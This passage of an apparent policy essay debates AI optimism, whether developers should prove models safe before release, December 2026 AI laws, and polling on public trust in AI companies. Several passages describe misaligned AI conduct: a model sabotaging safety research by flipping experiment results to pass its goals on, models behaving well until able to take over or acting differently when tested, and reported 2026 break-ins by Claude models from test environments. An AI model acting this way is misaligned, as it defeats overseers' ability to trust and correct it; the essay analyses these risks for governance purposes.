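Garriga-Alonso replied to Hubinger in the comments on Hubinger's post, where they discussed how many mistakes developers can safely make. Garriga-Alonso compared AI development to bridge building, where engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. He thought AI developers can learn from failures in the same way because no single new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over the world. Developers can also use each model they trust to help supervise a slightly more capable successor.

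Hubinger agreed that no single model was likely to take over directly. He worried about developers using models to do safety research and design the next generation. A misaligned model could sabotage this work and pass its goals on to its successor, which might be capable enough to act on them. The developers would think they were learning from each generation while the problem got worse.

Garriga-Alonso expected sabotage to show up in the model's written reasoning or in tests of its internal activity. Hubinger thought some kinds of sabotage would take very little reasoning. A model might only have to flip the sign on some experiments, so that a method that made models worse seemed to make them better. Another commenter answered that the model would have to plan much more carefully if researchers cross-checked its work and set traps for it. This seems right, but the optimistic forecast then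 depends on developers running these checks.

They also disagreed about how fast the problem is growing. Hubinger argued that AI's abilities increase exponentially, so the gap between each model and its successor widens, which makes it harder for the older model to supervise the newer one. A commenter replied that the growth rate depends on the measure. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but combined scores across many benchmarks have risen at a fairly steady rate. Neither measure directly tests whether an older model can catch a newer one trying to deceive it.

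Shah accepts that trial and error has a limit. At some point models will become strong enough to take over, and a model that recognized this point could behave well until it got there. The methods that worked on weaker models would then have to work the first time on the stronger one. He is optimistic because researchers can study most of the underlying problems beforehand, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

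People who hold this view expect early warnings like the four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in 2026. None was a catastrophe, and the company could learn from them. But they also cast some doubt on the claim that existing tools will probably suffice, because Anthropic is among the companies that work hardest on alignment. Much depends on whether developers fixed the cause or only the symptom, which outsiders can't easily tell.

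### AI as a normal technology

Other optimists expect AI to be less extraordinary than either side assumes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". Barak used the phrase in a reply to a commenter who wanted to discuss a world in which AGI is at least 20 years away. In that world, he wrote, AI's effects might not be very large, and past technologies would be a reasonable guide to them. Life expectancy and other measures of well-being have risen fairly steadily over the long run as technology advanced, so he argued that we should start by assuming AI will do more good than harm. Barak himself expects AI to reshape society, and he admitted that there is less past experience to go on in that case.

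A commenter replied that technologies have been beneficial in the long run but not always in the short run. By some accounts, he said, average wages took up to a hundred years to recover from the disruption caused by inventions such as the industrial loom, which is longer than a young worker can wait. Barak hoped for a better result this time because public opinion matters much more today than the opinions of English factory workers did in the 1700s, and because faster growth would make it easier to pay for a safety net. But he thought the outcome would depend mainly on politics, and cited the printing press, which he said weakened the state in Europe and strengthened it in China.

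The history of past technologies also includes the work people did to make them safer. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation because they worked without shielding. For a long time, people made new products safe only after the products had hurt someone. During the 20th century, governments increasingly required tests before sale, especially for medicines. People who cite this history as a reason for optimism about AI are also relying on that safety work.

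People may tell a pollster that AI will turn out well out of either optimism or complacency. An optimist can think that AI's risks are real and serious, and expect people to overcome them by working on them. A complacent person dismisses the risks and so sees little need for that work. The two would disagree about whether a developer should hire more safety researchers.

### When "by default" includes other people's effort

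Forecasts that things will go well "by default" often assume that somebody will do a lot of work. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) used the phrase for a future in which researchers keep using whatever seems to work and end up with an aligned system anyway. He put the chance at about 10%. Shah's estimate of 90%, from a year earlier, conflicts with Wentworth's less than it seems to, because Shah was counting on AI researchers to notice problems and fix them.

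People interpreted Shah's figure differently. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* noted that the interviewer had asked about things going well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". One later summary described the figure as the chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, and another as the chance of avoiding one route to extinction without more help from longtermists. A reader who saw only the number could easily conclude that safety research was unnecessary.

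Garriga-Alonso's title also overstates his argument. In his reply to Hubinger, he wrote that alignment was on track partly because researchers at Anthropic were doing a great job, and added, "If we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape". He advised them to continue and everyone else to work on something different. He is claiming that the world is already making enough special effort, which may be true but is not a reason to make less.

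If a risk depends on how many people work to prevent it, an accurate forecast of that risk can become wrong because people believe it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% if 5,000 people work to prevent it and 10% if only 1,000 do. A forecaster sees 5,000 people at work and correctly announces that the risk is 3%. This reassures funders and researchers, 4,000 people move to other problems, and the risk rises to 10%. One optimist in the discussion of Shah's newsletter accepted part of this reasoning, writing that a risk would seem more likely to him if people cared less about it.

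The effect of a reassuring forecast depends on who believes it. No developer will dismiss its safety team because the nurse in Ohio stops worrying. But legislators take some notice of what voters worry about, and young researchers choose careers partly by what seems urgent. Confidence inside a developer would matter most, because its managers decide how much to spend on testing. One of Barak's commenters suspected that laboratories tend to attract optimists. A forecaster can reduce the danger of complacency by stating what the forecast depends on, for instance that things will probably go well if this many people keep working on the risks.

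Alarm can also make people less effective at reducing a risk. In the discussion of Barak's post, a commenter who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone said he was worse at preventing this when he felt it deeply. He had the impression that the climate activists most convinced of doom were often less effective, because they dismissed real progress and lost energy to distress and infighting. Another reader objected that people who wrongly believe climate change will end humanity may simply be worse at judging evidence. Neither had data, but the first commenter's experience shows that people can work hard on a risk without dwelling on it.

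Even steady effort may not lower the risk as much as the researchers hope. Another commenter argued that a company's owners will accept a certain amount of risk, so when alignment researchers make a model safer, the owners use the gain to move faster. Drivers might similarly speed up after getting better brakes. If the commenter is right, a forecaster who counts the safety work but not the owners' response to it will be too optimistic. The argument is also a reason to require a level of safety rather than an amount of safety work.

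### From "probably fine" to "safe enough"

Even if the optimists are right that a good outcome is the most likely one, the risk may still be too high to justify releasing a model. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, any single release would probably be fine, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 releases would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

One reader of Barak's post made the point with a joke in which a ship's crew tell the captain they have an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg, and he tells them to concentrate on the other 20%. The captain's mistake is to follow advice meant for passengers. Barak would agree, since he wrote that it makes "absolute sense" for companies and societies to worry about doom as long as its probability is meaningfully above zero. Shah also thinks a plausible risk of catastrophe justifies a significant effort to prevent it, and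 he has spent his career on that effort.

A developer that wants to call a model safe enough needs evidence about that model and its safeguards. Such evidence may not exist yet for the most advanced future systems. The founder of Resolution, a new AI safety nonprofit, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling AI smarter than people could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

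Optimists can answer that if AI is going to cure diseases, people will die while developers wait for such an argument. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Shah said that developers had been right to keep using AI systems while researchers worked on making them fairer, because the systems did more good than harm in the meantime. That reasoning is persuasive when the harm is limited and someone can correct it later. A developer can retrain an unfair model and compensate the people it harmed, but could do neither after the kind of catastrophe Hubinger fears.

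## The case for requiring proof of safety before release

Supporters of safeguards before deployment argue that some harms, such as a pandemic, cannot be undone. They conclude that a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, as a drug company does with a new medicine.

### Who should have to prove what

The argument begins with consent. Patients never agreed to the risk that an AI-assisted attack would shut down their hospital's computers. But people put up with many risks they didn't choose, such as other people's driving. Drivers don't have to prove before each trip that they won't hurt anyone, but they do need a license and a car that meets safety standards. So the lack of consent is a reason to give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable, but not a reason to demand that there be none.

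The developer holds most of the evidence about a model, so an outsider would struggle to show that the model is dangerous. If a developer may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, it has a reason not to test thoroughly, because a bad result can only cause it trouble. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe gives it a reason to test, because a missing test counts against it.

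Finally, some harms are permanent. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) singled out biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It chose them partly because the harm could be severe and "difficult to reverse". A developer that wrongly holds back a safe model can usually release it a few months later. But delay can also lead to deaths, which are also permanent, so the argument has to rest on the scale of the harm as well as its permanence.

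Supporters conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof, so that a model is not released when the evidence for its safety is unclear. Anthropic, for example, was free to release Mythos 5.1 on its own uncertain judgment that the model could not replace weapons experts. If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof, it would have had to convince someone else before it could release the model.

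A requirement to prove safety leaves open how strong the proof must be. Nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, and even statistical evidence takes many tests. If a developer runs *n* independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what real users do, including malicious ones. A standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban. A more workable rule would require the developer to convince a competent outsider that the remaining risk is low enough, given the benefits.

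### How far AI resembles medicines and aircraft

An American drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in increasingly large trials. It can't sell the medicine until the Food and Drug Administration decides that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Congress first required companies to show safety before sale in 1938, after a drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears.

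Both industries still develop complex products under these rules, so requiring proof doesn't have to stop innovation. But their methods don't transfer easily to AI. A drug trial tests whether a certain dose helps people with a certain disease. People use the same AI model for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and some try hard to get past its safeguards. Researchers have no agreed test that covers all of this. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

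Unlike medicines in a warehouse, a model can do harm before release. The Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 did so from test environments. A developer may also use a model internally for months, perhaps to help build its successor, and someone could steal it in that time. A check just before release would come too late to prevent any of this. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

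### The instruments

The mildest option is to require developers to publish test results. If they have to do so before release, outsiders can object in time, but they can't stop the release.

Independent testing lets outsiders try the model themselves, before or after release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic says it already submits its systems to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. An audit is often narrower and may check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

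A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. British regulators use safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might claim that offering a model through a monitored chat service won't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters block requests for the rest, and that monitors catch people who get past the filters. It would give evidence for each, and reviewers would look for the weakest claim. If testers often got past the filters, the developer would have to rely on the other claims or add protections. The developer makes its case before release and has to revise it when the model or its use changes.

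Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than any other policy instrument, because it makes releasing a model illegal until a regulator approves it. A license could also be required for training or internal use.

Under a power to block or recall, by contrast, the developer can go ahead unless the government steps in, and the government usually has to justify doing so. It can block a model before release or recall it afterward. Recall works if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it works badly for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the copies stay on other people's computers.

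Liability applies only after harm, when victims sue for compensation. Under ordinary negligence rules, they have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Strict liability would remove the need to show carelessness. The prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful, though bankruptcy limits how much it can lose.

### What the law requires in December 2026

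Neither the European Union nor any of the American laws below requires developers to prove to a regulator that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it.

| Law | When it applies | Main requirements | Proof before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
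| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report before release, report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No |
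| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards and registration for AI auditors | No |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to write a report before release explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to accept it before releasing the model.

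The three state safety laws share a template, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In New York and Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company of that size.

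New York has also set up an independent center to evaluate advanced AI and help review developers' frameworks, with $55 million in funding, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company is following its own framework. The law doesn't let the state decide which models are good or bad. The law firm Akerman compares it to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves others to judge them. A committee version of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, but only from 2030, because the Assembly wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

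California's two newer laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can still help a developer reduce its legal liability. The November recommendations, which are not yet law, would go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

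Congress has passed no comparable law, and the White House accord is voluntary. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes bipartisan bills that would require evaluations before deployment or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had passed by late November. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. One of the bill's sponsors published a revised outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

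### Developers that ask for binding rules

Anthropic's June framework would make the largest developers hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk reports, have access to its most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Anthropic also wanted the government to have some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one of the several options it set out, an agency could fine a developer or forbid further releases if the evaluator was unqualified, had too little access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe.

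Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge for one. So although the bill would require developers to test their models, the government would have to prove that a release was too dangerous. The draft is early and private, and its terms may change.

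OpenAI published a plan in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the plan's evaluator could not block a release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation of the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had declined to support. He wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". This comes close to accepting the burden of proof, but Lehane didn't say whom a developer would have to convince, or whether that person could stop a release.

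### Objections and replies

Requiring proof takes time, and people go without the new model's benefits in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the approach behind SB 53, lists scientific discovery, productivity and social well-being among the possible gains. Critics of the FDA similarly argue that the agency may be too cautious, because the public blames it for approving a bad drug but seldom for the patients who died waiting for a good one.

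Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test delays a release by three months, each month of delay costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage. The delay costs $6 billion, so the test is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.2% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Testing a minor update may have a much smaller chance of doing so, which is a reason to reserve long tests for models with new and dangerous abilities. The cost of delay should include only the benefits the new model adds, since people can keep using the old one.

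A second worry is that delay helps rivals. A binding rule would delay domestic rivals too, and the United States could make Chinese developers pass the same test before selling to Americans, but it couldn't stop them from releasing models elsewhere. If American companies were six months ahead, a six-week test would use up about a quarter of their lead in the market. Their technical lead might shrink much less, because their researchers could keep working during the test. But if the rules also covered training and internal use, delays there would slow the research itself. Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. He may be right about customers, but armies and spies could use a powerful model whether or not the public trusted it.

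Large firms may gain from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. The state laws reduce this problem by placing their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company that could train a dangerous model would avoid those duties, and Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed may fall. Exempting small firms also doesn't stop the largest ones from lobbying for tests they already pass.

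Regulators may not know enough to judge the proof. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully replicate the expertise, resources and access needed to evaluate the most advanced systems. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that companies have much of the expertise, and that governments risk entrenching bad policies by acting too early or leaving people exposed by acting too late. They favor letting companies design the precautions while the government checks the results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

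Supporters can answer that putting the burden of proof on developers reduces the expertise a regulator needs, since finding a flaw in someone else's argument is easier than building the whole case. The regulator would still need people who can find the flaw, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. While good evaluators are scarce, a company may also hire the least demanding one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

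Even a competent regulator can give false reassurance. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes had killed 346 people by March 2019. An AI model that passes its tests might also fail in use, and customers might take fewer precautions because it had passed. The risk is greater if approval protects the developer in court, because the developer then has less reason to keep looking for faults. Anthropic's June framework would give no such protection for complying with federal rules. A regulator could also approve a model only for stated uses and a limited time, so that the developer would have to show again that it was safe.

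## How far the public trusts AI developers

Most Americans seem unwilling to take an AI developer's word that its systems are safe, and requiring proof of safety makes most sense to people who hold that view. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, only 8% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Another 25% had some confidence, 59% had not too much or none, and 6% were not sure.

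Other pollsters have reported that between 12% and about a third of Americans trust AI companies or the people who run them. They also disagree about whether Americans trust the government more or less than the companies. The results differ largely because the pollsters asked different questions.

### The main American surveys

By far the largest survey comes from a developer, Anthropic (2026), which had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It was the first wave of a series called the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov drew a separate sample from its opt-in online panel for each state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, with quotas for age, gender, education and race. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most of these places and about 500 in six of them.

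This design lets Anthropic compare states, but the sample has too many people from small states. After weighting, the national margin of error is 0.6 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 27,000. As with any opt-in panel, the margin doesn't cover errors from relying on volunteers.

Anthropic found that 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose more than one. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of companies like itself, though the high figure for experts suits its campaign for independent evaluators.

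*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses a survey of 1,048 adults that the polling company Morning Consult ran on May 6, 2026. Respondents said which of 32 statements about US AI companies they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. The survey also came unusually close to measuring honesty and motive separately. Thirteen percent agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 13% that they sincerely want to limit the harms. These results give no sign that people trust the companies' honesty more than their motives, or the reverse. The same share, 13%, agreed that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

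The other 88% do not necessarily distrust the leaders. Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to find, was chosen by just 31%. Many respondents probably had no firm view, or ticked only a few items in a long list.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports further results from the company's June survey of 1,690 adults, conducted during the dispute between Anthropic and the federal government over Fable 5. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Only 9% thought the regulations proposed by AI companies were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to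 benefit themselves. Developers therefore can't count on much public credit for proposing binding rules.

The most recent figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Key finding* (2026). In November 2026, 33% of adults said they had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. Tech company leaders include people whose companies don't build general-purpose AI models, so this figure is only a rough guide to trust in AI developers.

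| Survey | Date | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% high confidence, 25% some, 59% little or none |
| Pew Research Center | November 2026 | Tech company leaders, to act in the public's best interests | 33% confident |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
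| Verasight | June 2026 | Anthropic or the government, to judge the safety of models | 14% Anthropic, 30% government |
| Laughlin | May 2026 | Whether AI company leaders are credible and trustworthy | 12% agree |

### Why the figures run from 8% to a third

Much of the range depends on which answers the pollster counts as trust. Pew's February figure is 8% if only the top two answers count and 33% if "some" counts as well. Pew used a different scale in November, and *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% had a fair amount. The February result could be reported as "only 8% trust AI companies" and the November result as "a third trust tech leaders", even though about a third of respondents gave a middling or better answer both times.

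Whether "some" confidence should count as trust depends on what the trust is for. Someone who thinks OpenAI tests its models carefully but releases them too soon could fairly report some confidence in the company, but wouldn't accept its word that a model with dangerous hacking abilities is safe enough. As an estimate of how many people would take a company's word on that, 33% is probably too high. But 8% may be too low, since about 16% of Americans in other surveys would give companies the final say or let them write their own rules. Unless the samples differ a great deal, some of those people must have less than high confidence in the companies.

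Trust in the US government varies just as much with the wording of the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, includes two international surveys from spring 2025. In one, by Pew, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In the other, by the polling company Ipsos, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. In Pew's separate American survey, the share with at least some confidence was 29% in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026, and the share with high confidence was 7% and then 5%. The form of the question explains the gap better than a change in opinion does, since trust is unlikely to have jumped to 44% between those dates and fallen back.

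Pollsters also find more distrust when people who know nothing about a company or person answer anyway. Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing" and records "don't know / no opinion" as an answer. In March and April 2026, 32% trusted OpenAI a lot or some, 23% trusted it not much or not at all, and 44% had no opinion. The figures for Anthropic were 17%, 9% and 73%.

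TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked whether they trusted nine people in the industry to act responsibly on AI. Three quarters said they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared with about 70% for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Young adults may know more about Anthropic than older adults do, but it is unlikely that so many have formed a low opinion of its chief executive. Many probably meant that they had no reason to trust someone they didn't know.

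Another poll ranked the same executives in a different order. On May 2–4, 2026, co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), an announcement of the results by the consultancy Veleonis, reports that unfavorable views of Amodei exceeded favorable ones by 33 points, compared with 51 points for OpenAI's Sam Altman and 66 for Zuckerberg.

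Trust also depends on whether people are judging a product, a company or its leaders. In April 2026, Morning Consult found that trust still exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points across ten AI brands. But when it asked in May whether AI companies as a group could be trusted to use AI responsibly, those who said no outnumbered those who said yes by 14 points. Several of the ten brands are chatbots, and someone who finds Gemini useful for homework may say she trusts it without having thought about how Google tests for biological risks. Answers are usually harsher when pollsters ask about the people in charge. Quinnipiac, for example, found that 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders.

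Co/efficient also found that voters viewed the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points, so product satisfaction can't explain everything. Co/efficient polled registered voters about politics and data centers, while Morning Consult tracks brands among consumers, so the gap between their results could come from either the people or the setting. Both polls found that few people have settled on a developer they trust. When co/efficient asked voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% said none or weren't sure, and Google came first with 10%.

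None of these questions is about a specific safety claim, such as OpenAI's claim that its protections made Astra safe enough to release. Someone with little confidence in AI companies might still believe a particular test result, especially if an outside tester confirmed it. The surveys measure the trust that developers start with when they make such claims, which is low by almost any count.

### Whether Americans trust the government more

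In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who doubted the companies. But Anthropic and Verasight both found that more people trusted the government than AI companies. Both supporters and opponents of self-regulation could therefore find survey results to cite.

Pew may have measured views of the government's competence, since it asked whether the government would regulate "effectively". Anthropic and Verasight may instead have measured views about who should have authority. Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions, and Verasight found that about three times as many people wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute as wanted companies to have it. Someone may expect the government to regulate badly but still think that elected officials, not companies, have the right to decide.

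The co/efficient poll gives the clearest evidence that people distinguish between wanting AI regulated and trusting Congress to do it. It found that 58% of voters favored more federal regulation of AI, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Since those shares add up to 141%, at least 41% of voters must have held both views.

Morning Consult found something similar when it asked whether each of 16 groups and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The federal government came last, with distrust exceeding trust by 28 points, twice the margin for AI companies. Because respondents were asked about the government's own use of AI, doubt about its competence as a regulator can't fully explain the result. Americans seem to have a low opinion of the federal government in general. It does worse than AI companies when people are asked about conduct, but better when they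 are asked who should decide.

The answers to Verasight's question about Anthropic fit this pattern less well. Judging whether a model is safe takes technical competence, yet about twice as many respondents chose the government as chose Anthropic. One reason might be that Anthropic would be judging its own product. Another reason is that most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, so they were choosing between a familiar institution and a company they barely knew. The dispute over Fable 5 probably also pushed some people to take sides.

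To test this properly, researchers would need to ask similar groups of people about the same institutions, and randomly vary whether the question concerns competence, impartiality or the right to decide. Until they do, the distinction between competence and authority is a reasonable explanation that fits most of the evidence. Low confidence in government is weak evidence that the public wants developers to regulate themselves. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts, which suggests that many people would prefer them to either government or developers.

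Distrust of AI companies may also have little to do with AI. In August 2026 Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes him as saying that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry, for reasons that go back decades. Morning Consult's comparison partly supports him, because AI companies scored slightly better on trust than large tech companies and clearly better than news organizations.

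The public also distrusts AI brands more than most others. Morning Consult tracks distrust in 198 categories of products and companies, counting only people who have heard of each brand. Tobacco ranks first and AI 10th, just behind hard seltzer. Prescription medicines are also slightly more distrusted than AI, even though the FDA has to approve them before sale. So requiring developers to prove their models safe to a regulator might protect the public better without increasing its trust in developers.

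### What has changed since 2023

The best-known early figure is that 82% of American voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. It comes from a YouGov poll of 1,001 people on July 18–21, 2023, for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to deploying AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported the result. Respondents could trust the executives in other matters and still not want them to regulate their own industry, so the question measured opposition to self-regulation as much as distrust. Comparing the result with Pew's 59% therefore doesn't show that distrust has fallen since 2023.

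Pew asked its question about companies in the same words in August 2024 and February 2026, so the results can be compared. They hardly changed, with the share of respondents who had high confidence staying at 8% and the share who had doubts staying at 59%.

The national total stayed stable because opposite changes within the parties canceled out. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were doubtful about companies in 2024. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party.

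Doubt about government regulation changed even more, probably because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. People asked about "the government" are partly judging the current president. The share of Republicans who doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats who doubted it rose from 54% to 74%. The national figure rose from 62% to 67%, which is more than sampling error would usually produce.

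Morning Consult's monthly data show more movement than Pew's two surveys could. Average trust minus distrust for the ten AI brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin links the fall to bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, chatbots' effects on mental health, and deepfakes. The timing fits, but that alone doesn't show that the news caused the fall. Among individual brands, Gemini gained 6 points over the year to April 2026, while OpenAI lost about 2 and xAI lost 5.5.

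Morning Consult found that the share of people using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust began to fall. Rising use is poor evidence of trust in developers, because O'Neill's exception for people without a real choice may apply to some users.

Most of these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Pew's November figure came afterward, but one figure can't show whether trust changed. The incidents may not have turned people sharply against AI itself. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found opinion of AI evenly split in early October, at 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable, compared with 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable a month earlier. People can like a technology and distrust its makers, so this is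 only indirect evidence about developers.

### Who trusts developers more

Republicans now trust AI companies more than Democrats do, according to both Morning Consult and Pew. In April 2026, average trust in AI brands exceeded distrust by about 18 points among Republicans and 7.4 points among Democrats. But Republicans' trust did not extend to Anthropic during its dispute with a Republican administration. In Verasight's June survey, 38% of Republicans trusted the government more to judge the safety of AI models, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Partisan trust in AI companies in general may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a particular company's claims.

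Income makes a larger difference than party. Among people earning at least $100,000, those who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who didn't by 11 points. Among people earning less than $50,000, distrust led by 22 points. Better-paid people may see more benefit from AI at work, or they may have better experiences with companies and institutions generally. Morning Consult's figures don't show which explanation is right.

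Trust varies less regularly with age. Average trust in AI brands exceeded distrust by 17.7 points among millennials, who are roughly 30 to 45, by 9.3 among baby boomers, and by only 4.1 among Generation Z, the youngest adults. Laughlin notes that Generation Z tends to trust consumer brands less in general, though the gap was especially large for AI. Pew also found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. These figures don't support the common assumption that distrust will fade as younger people replace older ones.

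Frequent users are more trusting, most clearly in Britain. In a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, daily users were the only group in which more people viewed AI companies favorably (41%) than unfavorably (34%). Among people who never used AI, 76% had an unfavorable view. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, but people who already distrust them are less likely to start. Experience doesn't always help, since 69% of former users had an unfavorable view.

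### Other countries

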